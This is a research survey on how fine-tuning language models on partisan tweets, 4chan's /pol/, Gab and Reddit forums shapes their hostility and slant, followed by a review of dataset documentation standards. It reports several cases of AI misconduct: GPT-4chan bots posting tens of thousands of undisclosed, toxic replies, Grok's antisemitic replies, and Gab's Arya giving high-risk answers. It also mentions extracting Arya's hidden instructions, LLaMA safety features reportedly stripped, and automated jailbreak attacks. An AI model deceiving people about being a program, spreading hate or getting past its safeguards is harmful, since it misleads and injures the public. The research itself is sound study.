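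The next table gives the results for all twelve models as percentages. The figures before fine-tuning are averages of the published counts. Those after fine-tuning are rough because they are converted from the study's regression coefficients.

| Sentences | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on partisan tweets |
|---|---|---|
| "We are", positive | 47% | about 47% |
| "They are", positive | 32% | about 16% |
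| "We are", negative | 11% | about 20% |
| "They are", negative | 19% | about 62% |

The share of positive "We are" sentences hardly changed. Hu and colleagues call the advantage of "We are" sentences in positive sentiment "ingroup solidarity", and it rose from 86% to 361% because positive sentences about "them" became half as common. The large change was in negative sentences about "them", which went from about one in five to about three in five. By this count, hostile sentences became a little over three times as common, whereas Hu and colleagues say that the models became roughly five times more hostile to outsiders.

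"Hostile" is also a loose description because the classifier measures sentiment. It would probably count "They are suffering" as negative even if the writer were sympathetic. But the published examples suggest that much of the negativity was hostile. The Republican version of GPT-2 generated "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America," and the Democratic version generated "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters."

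Both biases rose more for the Republican data than for the Democratic data. Party may not explain the difference, because the Republican data also came from fewer and more active users, and from a period when a Republican was president. Lists with equal thresholds and a cap on tweets per account would make a fairer comparison.

A more serious gap is that Hu and colleagues don't describe a model fine-tuned on tweets from people outside the two lists. They compared the partisan models with the original models, which had learned mostly from web pages. In the brain-rot experiment, random tweets accounted for much of the damage that had first appeared to come from viral ones. Something similar could be true here, since people on Twitter may often complain about "them" whether or not they follow any politicians. The study doesn't separate how much of the increase from 19% to 62% came from switching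 to Twitter and how much came from selecting partisans.

### Removing sentences and keeping the accounts

Hu and colleagues also tested which parts of the tweets mattered. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on seven versions of the partisan data. One version was complete. Three left out half of the positive sentences containing words such as "we", half of the negative sentences containing words such as "they", or half of both. The other three left out all of the first kind, all of the second, or all of both.

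Removing half made little difference. Removing all of either kind reduced the biases further, and removing all of both lowered them to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below, leaving almost no difference in positive sentiment between "We are" and "They are".

It is a little surprising that removing half of the negative "they" sentences had such a weak effect, because by the mixture formula it should halve the odds that a generated "they" sentence is negative. One possible reason is that the researchers used VADER to find the sentences to remove and a different classifier to judge the output, so hostile sentences with no obviously negative words would have stayed in the data. The models may also have picked up the tone from tweets that name their targets without using the word "they".

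For each party, all seven versions came from the same accounts. An outsider with a complete list of those accounts would also need to know about the filter to tell the most hostile model from the least hostile one.

### The effect of instruction tuning

Hu and colleagues tested 77 models, most without partisan fine-tuning, to see whether instruction tuning reduces these biases. Across the 56 models that could continue the prompts "We are" and "They are", the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "We are" than for "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher for "They are" than for "We are". In human sentences from four large collections of web text, the gaps were 68% and 70%, respectively. The chat models mostly had smaller gaps than the base models, and GPT-4 had almost none.

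The chat models got a different prompt, though. They tended to repeat themselves when asked to finish "We are", so the researchers gave each one a random sentence from the web as context and asked for a sentence beginning with those words. A few models could handle both prompts, including the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, a small Google model. Changing the prompt alone removed nearly all of Gemma's apparent hostility. Its odds ratio for negative sentences was 8.66 with the simple prompt and 1.27 with the longer one, where 1 means no difference between "We are" and "They are".

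Comparing related models with the same prompt is more reliable. Hu and colleagues compared three families of base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In their regression, the odds ratio for negative sentences was about a quarter lower in the tuned versions, but tuning had no clear effect on the ratio for positive sentences. Instruction tuning therefore seems to help somewhat, though less than the chat models' scores suggest. In logs of real conversations, sentences written by chatbots still had 80% higher odds of being positive after "We are", and 57% higher odds of being negative after "They are".

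The order of training may matter too. BLOOMZ was already instruction-tuned, and before it was trained on partisan tweets, three of its four sizes showed no statistically significant hostility, even at the usual, looser threshold. After one epoch of partisan tweets, every size was more hostile, so the earlier instruction tuning evidently did not prevent the increase. Commercial developers usually do instruction tuning after training on raw text, an order Hu and colleagues did not test with partisan tweets.

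### Partisan news and Reddit

Developers can also select by the politics of a news outlet or forum, without classifying individual people. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues studied models trained on left-leaning and right-leaning news and Reddit text. According to a summary by He and colleagues, the models reinforced the polarisation in their training text. Feng's team then tested the models on detecting hate speech and misinformation, which involves judging text rather than writing it.

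Developers use such detectors to filter later datasets. If a detector built on a partisan model flags one side's insults more readily, it will remove more of that side's posts from the next collection, even if the developer never checks anyone's politics.

### Prompting a model to imitate partisans

Anyone who wants partisan tweets can prompt an existing model instead of training one. In the CommunityLM test, GPT-3 Curie matched surname search with its best prompt and scored 83.3% with the other three prompts.

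In that case, the model writes what its whole training collection suggests a Republican would say, without drawing directly on a list of accounts. The result can be a caricature. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models reply to political tweets in place of 1,186 real X users during the 2024 election, then compared the replies with the users' own. In one condition, the model received only a number for the user's political leaning. In the other, it received the user's username, bio and 30 of their tweets, which amounts to a very small user list in the model's input.

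DeepSeek's replies on behalf of Republicans were recognisably Republican about 45% of the time when it had only the number, and 95% of the time when it had the 30 tweets. But the tweets also made its replies for people with no strong leaning sound partisan, and the share that were neutral fell from 71% to 13%. About 13% of the human replies contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag, while for Mistral both figures were over 49%. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did. Google's Gemini models also wrote more toxic replies than real users when they had examples to imitate, though hardly any models did so without examples.

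Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to how developers train models, not to the prompts. Their evidence is weak, because they tried only two prompts and both drew attention to politics. The longer one told the model that the person's bio reflected their "ideology" and "values". A prompt that just showed 30 tweets and asked for another might have produced less exaggeration.

Fine-tuning can bring a model closer to how people write. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) compared a version of Llama with about 3 billion parameters with and without fine-tuning. They used posts by US and German politicians from the first half of 2023, along with ordinary users' replies. For English replies, fine-tuning raised the overlap with the person's actual reply from 1.9 to 23.9 on BLEU, a 100-point measure also used for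 translations. The sentiment of the replies also matched better. For German replies, BLEU rose only from 0.5 to 2.1.

Münker and colleagues attribute the difference between languages to the amount of text, since they collected 17.8 million English replies but only 185,000 German ones. The English score is also unusually high for free conversation, where two people rarely choose the same words. The study kept only the most active users, and people who reply to politicians that frequently may often repeat themselves. If so, part of the gain would come from stock phrases, and the method might work less well for people who post once a week.

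### Detecting fine-tuned posts

Tweets from a prompted model are fairly easy to detect, but fine-tuning the model makes them harder to detect. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) had GPT-4o write tweets on controversial subjects such as abortion and Brexit, telling it the topic and the stance to take. A detector trained on examples of its output distinguished these tweets from human ones with 99.9% accuracy. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 tweets from 2019 on random topics, the detector's accuracy fell to 71.6%. Human readers' accuracy fell from 61.2% to 53.9%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

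Those results are for a detector trained on text from the same model it was tested on. The accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector, fell from 94.5% to 49.4%. Detectors trained on text from closely related models also lost accuracy, even when those models had been trained on the same tweets. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 across the four models tested, and took at most three hours.

Dawkins and colleagues also found that the original GPT-4o used far more emojis in its tweets than people do, while the fine-tuned version used about as many. The original used too many hashtags, and the fine-tuned version used too few. Fine-tuning on ordinary tweets corrected the overuse of emojis, one of the habits that Nudo and colleagues found in prompted models, although the two teams used different models and tasks. Pagan and colleagues rated fine-tuning less highly, but their detection rates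 were close to the 71.6% here.

The study used nonpartisan tweets for fine-tuning, so it measures how well a model picks up the style of Twitter and provides little evidence about slant. A model fine-tuned on tweets from a party list would probably pick up the same style, however. Someone reading its output on X might not realise that a program wrote it, and would then have no reason to ask whose posts the model had learned from.

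### From GPT-2 to current models

The models in the two partisan-tweet experiments are tiny by current standards. CommunityLM used a model with 124 million parameters, and the largest that Hu and colleagues fine-tuned has 3 billion. Within that range, partisan tweets had much the same effect at every size, which is some reason to expect it in larger models. Hu and colleagues also compared models without partisan fine-tuning, across the 13 model families that came in several sizes. The larger models were very slightly more negative about "them" and no more positive about "us".

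The share of partisan text in the training data probably matters more than the number of parameters. Each party's collection has about 100 million tokens, and in the experiments it was the last text the model was trained on before the test. If a developer added the same collection to the more than 10 trillion tokens behind Grok 4.5, it would be about one part in 100,000, and the GPT-2 results give no reason to expect a visible skew from it. A whole platform's posts could make up a much larger share, but they would come from people of every political persuasion. A two-party experiment can't predict the resulting skew, which would depend on who posts most.

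In fine-tuning, however, a small collection can change even a large model. Dawkins and colleagues changed GPT-4o's style with only 2,000 tweets. They didn't measure its politics, but a large model that picks up the number of emojis in its training tweets would probably pick up the opinions in them too.

Larger models also start with more information about both parties. When prompted to speak as a partisan, the original GPT-2 scored 77.3% on the CommunityLM test, and GPT-3 Curie scored 93.3%. A current model can presumably write convincing tweets for either side before anyone fine-tunes it on accounts selected by party. Fine-tuning such a model on Republicans' tweets would add less information about what Republicans think, but could make it write like a Republican even when the prompt doesn't ask for that.

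Asking a finished chatbot for its views may not reveal this kind of skew. He and colleagues left GPT-4 out of their comparison because it refused to give personal opinions. Hu and colleagues' open-ended prompts are better suited to finding the skew, if the comparison includes a model trained on the same number of tweets from people on neither list.

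## Training on fringe platforms and single communities

Some developers train on everything from one platform or forum instead of choosing individual accounts. The data is still selected, because bans, moderation and users' own moves between platforms have already determined who posts there.

### How a platform selects its users

Gab, which Andrew Torba founded in 2016, attracted people who were unhappy with other social networks. Michigan Public (2017) reported on a "conservative exodus from Twitter", and Torba traced the site's origins to a controversy over how Facebook treated conservative topics. Early users varied, and one interviewee, a gay man with an immigrant partner, liked Gab because no algorithm chose what he read.

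In February 2024, WIRED described Gab as a haven for people removed from Twitter, Instagram and Facebook. DW's *Gab* found little on the site from outside the far right, although the site banned only threats of violence and illegal pornography. A platform with few rules can still have a narrow range of users, presumably because people who dislike what they find there don't stay. The New Republic reports that an early up-voting feature helped make some of Gab's worst posts its most popular, so a popularity cut-off on Gab would select very different text from the same cut-off on Reddit.

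A ban can also affect two data dumps at once. Most of the QAnon tweets that Elmas looked for in 2021 had disappeared from Twitter. If some of their authors moved to Gab, a Twitter archive collected after the tweets disappeared would contain too little of their writing, and a Gab archive would contain a lot of it. These news reports don't include the number of people who moved, so the size of the effect is unknown.

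### GPT-4chan

The best-known model trained on a single forum is GPT-4chan, which the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released in June 2022. He trained it on posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. According to The Next Web, /pol/ gets around 150,000 posts a day and is full of hate speech and conspiracy theories.

Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for one epoch on a data dump that other researchers had published in 2020 under the title *Raiders of the Lost Kek*. The dump holds about 134.5 million posts from 2016 to 2019. The *GPT-4chan* model card, by ykilcher, gives the intended use as reproducing text "according to the distribution of its input data", which is what the mixture formula predicts for any model trained this way.

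Posters on /pol/ are anonymous, so the formula can't be worked out person by person here. With no account names to list, nobody can calculate how much of the archive the most active posters wrote, and a few thousand regulars could have written most of it.

Kilcher then connected the model to a program that posted on /pol/ automatically. The first bot appeared under the flag of the Seychelles, and other users soon became suspicious. Some suspected a bot, and others suspected undercover government officials. Nine more bots ran alongside it on the second day, and together they wrote over 15,000 replies, more than 10% of that day's posts on /pol/. He switched the first bot off after 48 hours. After some changes, he ran the bots for one more day, which brought the total to over 30,000 posts in about 7,000 threads. Anyone who archived the board that week would have collected these posts along with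 the human ones.

People identified the GPT-4chan bots by their habit of posting replies with no text. Users of /pol/ do this too, but they usually attach a picture, and GPT-4chan could only write. The model probably learned the habit from posts whose pictures were missing from its training data. If so, the most noticeable quirk in its output came from the format of the data dump rather than from anyone's opinions.

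On the model's discussion page, KCramer's *Decision to Post* describes giving the model harmless tweets four times. Three attempts went badly wrong. One reply consisted of a single racial slur, and a sentence about climate change led to a conspiracy theory about Jews. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) reports that when someone asked the model how to get a girlfriend, it answered "by taking away the rights of women". KCramer guessed from the four attempts that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' 30,000 posts were toxic, but four attempts are far too few to support that estimate, and people tend to share the most shocking replies.

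The GPT-4chan model card suggests detecting toxic language by comparing how probable a text is under GPT-4chan and under the original GPT-J. Text that fine-tuning made much more probable likely resembles posts on /pol/. Kilcher says early experiments with this method were promising.

### A higher score for truthfulness

GPT-4chan also did better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions designed to catch models repeating common misconceptions. Kilcher called the model "more truthful" than "any other GPT out there", according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*.

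An article in The Gradient (2022), whose writer also signed a statement against Kilcher, gives good reasons to doubt that GPT-4chan's results on the TruthfulQA benchmark show it is more truthful than GPT-J and GPT-3. On the multiple-choice version, GPT-J and GPT-3 do worse than random guessing because the wrong answers are popular beliefs that the models have picked up. GPT-4chan also did worse than random, but by a slightly smaller margin. Fine-tuning may have made it lose some misconceptions and answer more randomly. On the version where models write their own answers, any answer that states nothing false counts as truthful, so a model that gives irrelevant answers can score well.

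Vee thinks the score is a fair criticism of the test and credits Kilcher with making it. The Gradient found no sign that Kilcher had presented the result that way at the time. A weakness in the test is still a more convincing explanation for the score than the idea that training on /pol/ makes a model honest.

A later remake supports the sceptics. frzr-labs made *Yotsuba* by training Qwen 2.5, a newer model with about 7 billion parameters, on over 2 million threads from a cleaned copy of the same archive. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 56.3 to 48.5. The two projects used different base models and cleaned the posts differently, but training on /pol/ may push models towards guessing, which would explain both results. Guessing would raise a score that starts below chance and lower one that starts well above it.

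Yotsuba's makers have another explanation, that conspiracy theories and satire made the model worse at picking out facts. Yet the model's largest drop was on a set of mathematics problems, from 36.3 to 27.8, which conspiracy theories can hardly explain. Some of the TruthfulQA loss is probably part of a general decline, like the one Xing and colleagues saw after training on tweets. The score on a standard test of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences barely changed, from 66.5 to 68.9, so someone who looked only at that score might not guess that the model had learned to write like /pol/.

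### The condemnation and Kilcher's reply

In June 2022 Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford published a statement, "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan", which 360 people had signed by July 5. They wrote that Kilcher's conduct "does not meet any test of reasonableness". The statement condemned the model's deployment, though AI Business reported it as condemning the model's creation. Liang wrote separately that there are "legitimate and scientifically valuable reasons" to train on toxic text. The main complaint was that Kilcher had posted 30,000 messages on a public forum without telling its users that a program had written them. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, pointed out that many of those users were underage and said no ethics board would have approved the experiment.

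Kilcher called it a prank and said that people on /pol/ expect bots and very bad language. Fortune (2022) reported that he also asked critics for "an actual, concrete instance" of harm. He argued that anything harmful people could do with his model, they could also do with GPT-2 or GPT-J, and he hadn't released the code for the bots.

This defence works better for the model than for the bots, because the archive and GPT-J were both public and a competent programmer could have repeated the training. But as The Gradient notes, a finished model can be used by people who couldn't or wouldn't train it themselves, and a lack of documented harm a few days after release doesn't prove much.

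Hugging Face, which hosted the model, at first kept it online with a warning but without the tool for trying it in a browser. It then restricted access and soon blocked all downloads. By then people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times, and someone had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

### Diluted 4chan text

The same archive produced a very different result in a pretraining experiment. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small amount of toxic text could make a model easier to correct later. They pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 (the cleaned web pages also used in the brain-rot experiment) with 4chan posts added. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 points. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained each version twice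 to reduce the effect of chance.

The idea behind the experiment is geometric. A model represents a concept, such as toxicity, roughly as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max_j |v_i · v_j|, for j ≠ i

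Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1. The result is 0 if concept i is at right angles to every other concept and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy model with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity behaves the same way, suppressing it in a model trained on very little toxic text will also disturb unrelated concepts.

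The researchers tried several corrections. They told the model in the prompt to be respectful, trained it on good answers (supervised fine-tuning), trained it on pairs of answers with one marked as better (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and pushed its internal numbers away from the toxic direction while it wrote (*steering*). They then gave the models prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts and used a commercial classifier to score the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. Each cell in the table gives the figure for clean pretraining, then the figure with 10% 4chan data. The last column is the average next-token penalty on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

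| Correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Penalty on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

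Without correction, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, as the mixture formula would predict. With each of the correction methods, it was less toxic than the clean model, although supervised fine-tuning made little difference.

The strong steering that produced the most dramatic figure, 2.6, also made the model worse at predicting text. Its penalty of 3.23 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 4%, compared with 7% before steering. It is fairer to compare models with similar penalties. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a penalty of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. The 4chan model scored 8.2 on ToxiGen against the clean model's 19.8, but 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts against 13.3, so it had an advantage on only one of the two tests. The DPO results are stronger evidence because they show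 a large advantage on both tests with almost no extra penalty.

With steering, toxicity on ToxiGen fell until 4chan text made up 10% of the training data and then rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues warn that other developers would have to find the best share for themselves. It isn't clear whether the share or the amount of 4chan text matters. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need a trillion tokens of 4chan to reach 10%, far more than this experiment used.

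The researchers also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to get harmful answers. Without steering, the attack worked on 80% of 200 requests for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 requests that could be chance.

These findings don't contradict GPT-4chan, because the models were trained differently. Kilcher used only /pol/ posts in the final stage of training and did not try to correct the result. Li and colleagues mixed 4chan with at least three times as much ordinary text from the start, and their conclusion depends on correcting the model afterward. The amount of 4chan text may have been similar, since their highest dose was about 5.6 billion tokens.

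A developer who publishes a model's parameters can't be sure that a correction will last. Li and colleagues cite earlier research which found that correction tends to bypass a model's ability to write toxic text without removing it, and that even well-meant fine-tuning can undo the correction. They didn't test whether a corrected model trained on 4chan data is easier to make toxic than one trained on clean data.

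### Models of single communities

Most forums are much milder than /pol/, and their effect on a model is harder to guess. In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) fine-tuned six copies of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on data dumps from the website Kaggle. One dump came from the subreddit WallStreetBets, where people discuss trading shares, and another from the subreddit NoNewNormal, which opposed COVID-19 measures until Reddit banned it. A third combined several cryptocurrency subreddits, and a fourth contained every Reddit post and comment that mentioned COVID-19. The last two came from outside Reddit, from the Muslim forum Ummah and the Christian forum ChristianChat.

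Each dump supplied between 1.5 and 2.8 million post-and-reply pairs. The researchers removed usernames, then trained for two epochs. With longer training, the models tended to generate text only about their forum's usual subjects, whatever the prompt.

Wald and Pfahler then asked each model about different groups of people, with questions such as "What do you think about XYZ?", and collected 13,300 replies per model. They scored the replies with VADER, from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The COVID-19 models' replies were bound to be gloomy, so they mainly compared groups within each model. The table shows some of these differences, calculated from their published averages. A positive number means replies about the first group were more positive.

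| Text used for fine-tuning | Christians minus Muslims | Rich minus poor | Asian minus white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-Neo) | 0.130 | 0.420 | 0.092 |
| Cryptocurrency subreddits | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.048 |
| WallStreetBets | 0.007 | 0.175 | 0.038 |
| COVID-19 posts from all of Reddit | 0.025 | 0.265 | 0.085 |
| NoNewNormal | 0.137 | 0.174 | −0.007 |
| Ummah | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.055 |
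| ChristianChat | 0.236 | 0.129 | 0.116 |

The two COVID-19 models make the most useful comparison because they share a subject but were trained on different communities. The model trained on posts from all of Reddit was almost equally positive about Christians and Muslims, while the NoNewNormal model clearly favoured Christians over Muslims. It also favoured Christians over Jewish people by 0.147, compared with 0.027 for the Reddit-wide model. An outsider couldn't have predicted this from the subject alone, though someone who knew the subreddit's reputation might have predicted it from the name.

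Fine-tuning reduced the gap between rich and poor in all six models, and the gap between Christians and Muslims in four, compared with the original GPT-Neo. A forum's text can replace a bias that the base model had, so one has to know the base model's biases to predict the result.

The model trained on WallStreetBets posts was by far the rudest, and wrote at least 18 of the 20 most toxic replies in the study. But it was about equally rude about Christians and Muslims. Nearly all its replies either contained abuse or dealt with banning someone from Reddit, so the model had also learned from the subreddit's moderation. The posts came from only two months, December 2020 to February 2021, which included the surge in GameStop's share price, when millions of newcomers joined the subreddit. A dump from a year earlier would have captured a smaller and probably different group of users.

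Small differences in the table don't mean much, because the averages have no margins of error and there was only one model per dump. Wald and Pfahler say NoNewNormal was the only model with an anti-Asian bias, but its replies about Asian people were just 0.007 less positive than those about white people, and more positive than those about Black people. VADER can also score a reply very wrongly. It gave a strongly positive score of 0.649 to a WallStreetBets reply that insulted women's intelligence.

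### What Gab trained on

In early 2023, Torba said that he would train an AI on 744 million Gab posts, and "probably" on the Bible and posts from /pol/, according to VICE's *White Supremacist Networks Gab and 8Kun Are Training Their Own AI Now*. Those Gab posts outnumber the posts in GPT-4chan's archive by more than five to one.

Gab released its first AI product, an image generator called Gabby, in February 2023. Thalen reported in *'Based AI'* that an alternative to ChatGPT was still to come. Gab released its chatbots in January 2024, and within weeks it had 91 characters, including Adolf Hitler and Donald Trump.

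WIRED found evidence that the default chatbot, Arya, got its opinions from its instructions. When someone prompted Arya to reveal those instructions, it produced a list that included believing that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 election was rigged. Chatbots can misreport their instructions, but Arya's answers matched the list when WIRED asked it about climate change and the election.

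Gab also offered left-leaning characters. One, called Far-Left Helen, described Gab and Torba as part of a far-right extremist movement. A model trained only on Gab posts would be unlikely to argue that convincingly. It seems more likely that Gab took a general-purpose model and gave each character its own instructions, perhaps after some fine-tuning on Gab posts. WIRED couldn't establish which model Gab used.

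Later accounts leave it unclear whether Gab trained its model on Gab posts. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI* (2025) states that the model was trained on content from Gab, then says in the next paragraph that no public information exists about how it was trained. The second statement fits the rest of the evidence better. Gab's plan to train on 744 million posts is documented, but nothing public shows that Gab carried it out.

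Arya's behaviour is much better documented than its training. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes a test of ten systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, with 1,800 prompts and responses about antisemitism, misogyny and migrants. ISD's report on that test, *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), rated 162 of Arya's 180 responses high-risk, far more than for any other system. ISD concluded that a system's design mattered more than how users phrased their prompts. But "design" includes both the training data and the instructions, and outsiders can't separate their effects because they can't run the same prompts on Arya's model without its instructions.

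An AI linked to the image board 8kun, formerly 8chan, may be a closer example of a model trained on a fringe platform. The site's owner, Jim Watkins, said he was training it on the site's content. In early 2024, WIRED looked at a public list of the AI's responses and found them practically incoherent.

### Deliberate propaganda

Researchers were already worried about deliberate use of extremist text in 2019, when a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California fine-tuned GPT-2 on writing from several extremist movements and found that the output reflected each movement's ideas. A year later, Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of the same institute reported that GPT-3 could produce similar text after seeing only a few examples in its input. Both models are now very old, and the studies are mainly of historical interest, but they matter for provenance because they show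 that by 2020 a slant could come from a prompt, not only from training text that someone could in principle have documented.

People have used both methods since. GNET (2023) found 4chan users sharing customised versions of Meta's leaked LLaMA model and claiming to have got around its safety features. Reporters for The New York Times' *See How Easily A.I. Chatbots Can Be Taught to Spew Disinformation* (2024) fine-tuned an open model from the French company Mistral on posts from Parler, a right-wing social network, to show how readily it would take on a slant. By early 2025, v2ray had released *GPT4chan-8B*, a Llama model trained on 4chan, under a licence that allows almost any use. Yotsuba's makers, by contrast, give access only to researchers and safety teams whose identity they can check.

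Arya probably reached far more people than any of these. On July 12, 2025, four days after xAI switched off Grok's account over its antisemitic replies, Gab began letting X users tag Arya in posts to get an answer. Torba had already praised the "brief glimpse of an uncensored Grok" in an email to Gab's users. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate counted more than 56,000 replies in the first few weeks, with over 9 million views. About a quarter of Arya's posts touched on antisemitism, Jewish culture or Israel, but that figure doesn't show how many posts were hateful or whether they changed anyone's mind. The replies are also public posts on X, so a developer who trained on everything from X that summer without filtering out bots would have included them, all from a single account.

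## What dataset documentation standards ask about account selection

Someone who handled the training data has to record which accounts' posts a text generator learned from, because the finished model doesn't come with a list. Since 2018 researchers have published several standard forms for describing a dataset. Most are voluntary, unlike the summaries of training data that EU rules require. Such a form helps an outsider foresee a skew only if honest answers have to reveal whose posts the dataset contains. A person can answer the general-purpose forms briefly and truthfully without mentioning the accounts.

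### Datasheets, data statements and data cards

The best-known form comes from *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), in which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that dataset creators answer a common set of questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. Creators state whether the dataset contains every possible instance or only a sample and, if it is a sample, what the larger set is. They also answer "what was the sampling strategy (for example, deterministic, probabilistic with specific sampling probabilities)?", which *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reprints along with the other questions.

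An instance is one item in the dataset, which for social-media text usually means one post. Jiang and colleagues could truthfully describe the CommunityLM tweets as a deterministic sample of Twitter, but an outsider would also need the thresholds that separated Democrats from Republicans and the date of the follow lists to know whose tweets trained the two models.

Creators are also asked whether the dataset is self-contained or relies on outside resources, such as tweets. The answer is useful because a dataset published as a list of tweet IDs relies on the platform to keep the tweets, so it can suffer the uneven losses that Elmas measured.

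Creators who fill in Microsoft's datasheet template also state whether they observed the data directly or inferred it (for example, "model-based guesses for age or language"). If they inferred it, they describe how they checked the result. For CommunityLM, the answer should show that "Republican" is a guess based on whom someone follows.

Gebru and colleagues stress that their questions are not a checklist and tell creators to omit any that don't apply. This keeps datasheets readable, but a reader can't tell a question that didn't apply from one the creator preferred to skip. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a collection of time-series datasets, uses a stricter rule. If the answer isn't in the sources, the record must mark the field as unknown or undocumented and state what is missing.

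Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's data statements, also from 2018, are designed for language data. Dataset creators explain why they chose the texts and describe the demographics of the people who wrote or spoke them. For a collection of verified users' tweets, the explanation would probably mention the verification badge. The demographic description might not help much, because a badge or party affiliation doesn't establish a user's age, gender or native language.

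Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues introduced Data Cards in 2022. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them as covering provenance, collection, representativeness and ethical considerations. Representativeness is the most promising of these for account selection, because assessing it seriously requires naming a group of people and comparing the dataset with it.

### Croissant

People write datasheets, data statements and data cards in ordinary prose, which software can't easily search or compare. Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, stores the description in a structured file. According to the *Croissant Format Specification*, this file generally describes the data without containing it.

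*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) introduced Croissant-RAI, an extension with fields for how people collected and labelled the data and what could go wrong when others use it. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* traces many of these fields to existing forms. The data collection field corresponds to Kaggle's documentation, and the fields for biases, limitations and social impact are based on Hugging Face's.

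A selection rule would naturally go in the field called "dataCollection". The MLCommons field table allows one free-text entry there, with no separate slots for a user list, a threshold or a date. Both "Tweets from verified users" and a full page of detail would be valid entries. Software can check that the field isn't empty, but not whether a reader could work out from it whose posts the dataset contains. A collection that combines two sources, as TweetBERT's did with celebrities and hashtags, has to describe both in the same entry.

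Croissant has spread quickly, and the Open Data Institute counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on Hugging Face alone. That number is a poor guide to how many include a selection rule, because hosting sites can generate the technical fields from the files, but a person has to write the rule.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS now requires authors who submit datasets to fill in a minimal set of the responsible-AI fields. Its announcement mentions limitations, potential biases and intended use. An author could satisfy all three by writing that the data come from Twitter, may reflect the biases of Twitter users and are intended for research.

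### The errors that TED-On names

General-purpose dataset forms have to suit photographs and medical records as well as tweets, but two others are specific to data from online platforms. Sen and colleagues developed one of them, TED-On, for social scientists who use posts to study the public. They adapted it from survey research, where the *target population* is the group a study is about and the *sampling frame* is the list from which researchers pick people to contact, such as a telephone directory. In platform data, the platform's users take the place of the directory.

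TED-On names the points at which the people in a dataset can come to differ from the target population, as well as errors in how researchers interpret their posts. Four of these names are especially useful for user lists.

*Platform coverage error* is the mismatch between the target population and the people on the platform. If a developer trained a model on Gab posts to write like American conservatives, most of them would be missing from the data even before the developer selected any accounts.

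*Trace selection error* comes from collecting the wrong traces. A trace is anything people leave behind on a platform, including posts, likes and follows. In Sen and colleagues' example, a researcher who wants searches about the US president and collects those containing "Trump" will also get searches about Melania Trump and card games, and will miss searches for "the president".

*User selection error* is the difference between the selected users and everyone on the platform. It can arise indirectly, for example when a keyword search misses teenagers because they use a different word for the president. It can also arise directly, when a researcher excludes people because of their stated location or age, or because they aren't on a list.

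*User reduction error* arises later, when someone cleans the data by removing bots, spammers or inactive accounts and misclassifies some of them. The TimeLMs rule of deleting the most active 1% of accounts falls into this category. The equivalent error for removing individual posts, as DialoGPT's makers did with a blocklist of offensive phrases, is called *trace reduction error*.

Sen and colleagues also note that selecting people by a list or a stated attribute limits a dataset to those who chose the marker or were given it by others. Twitter used to award the verified badge and X now sells it, so the badge has been both kinds of marker. Selecting by location causes a similar problem because some groups are less willing than others to reveal where they live. CommunityLM's requirement that users appear to live in the United States may therefore have excluded a larger share of some groups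 than of others.

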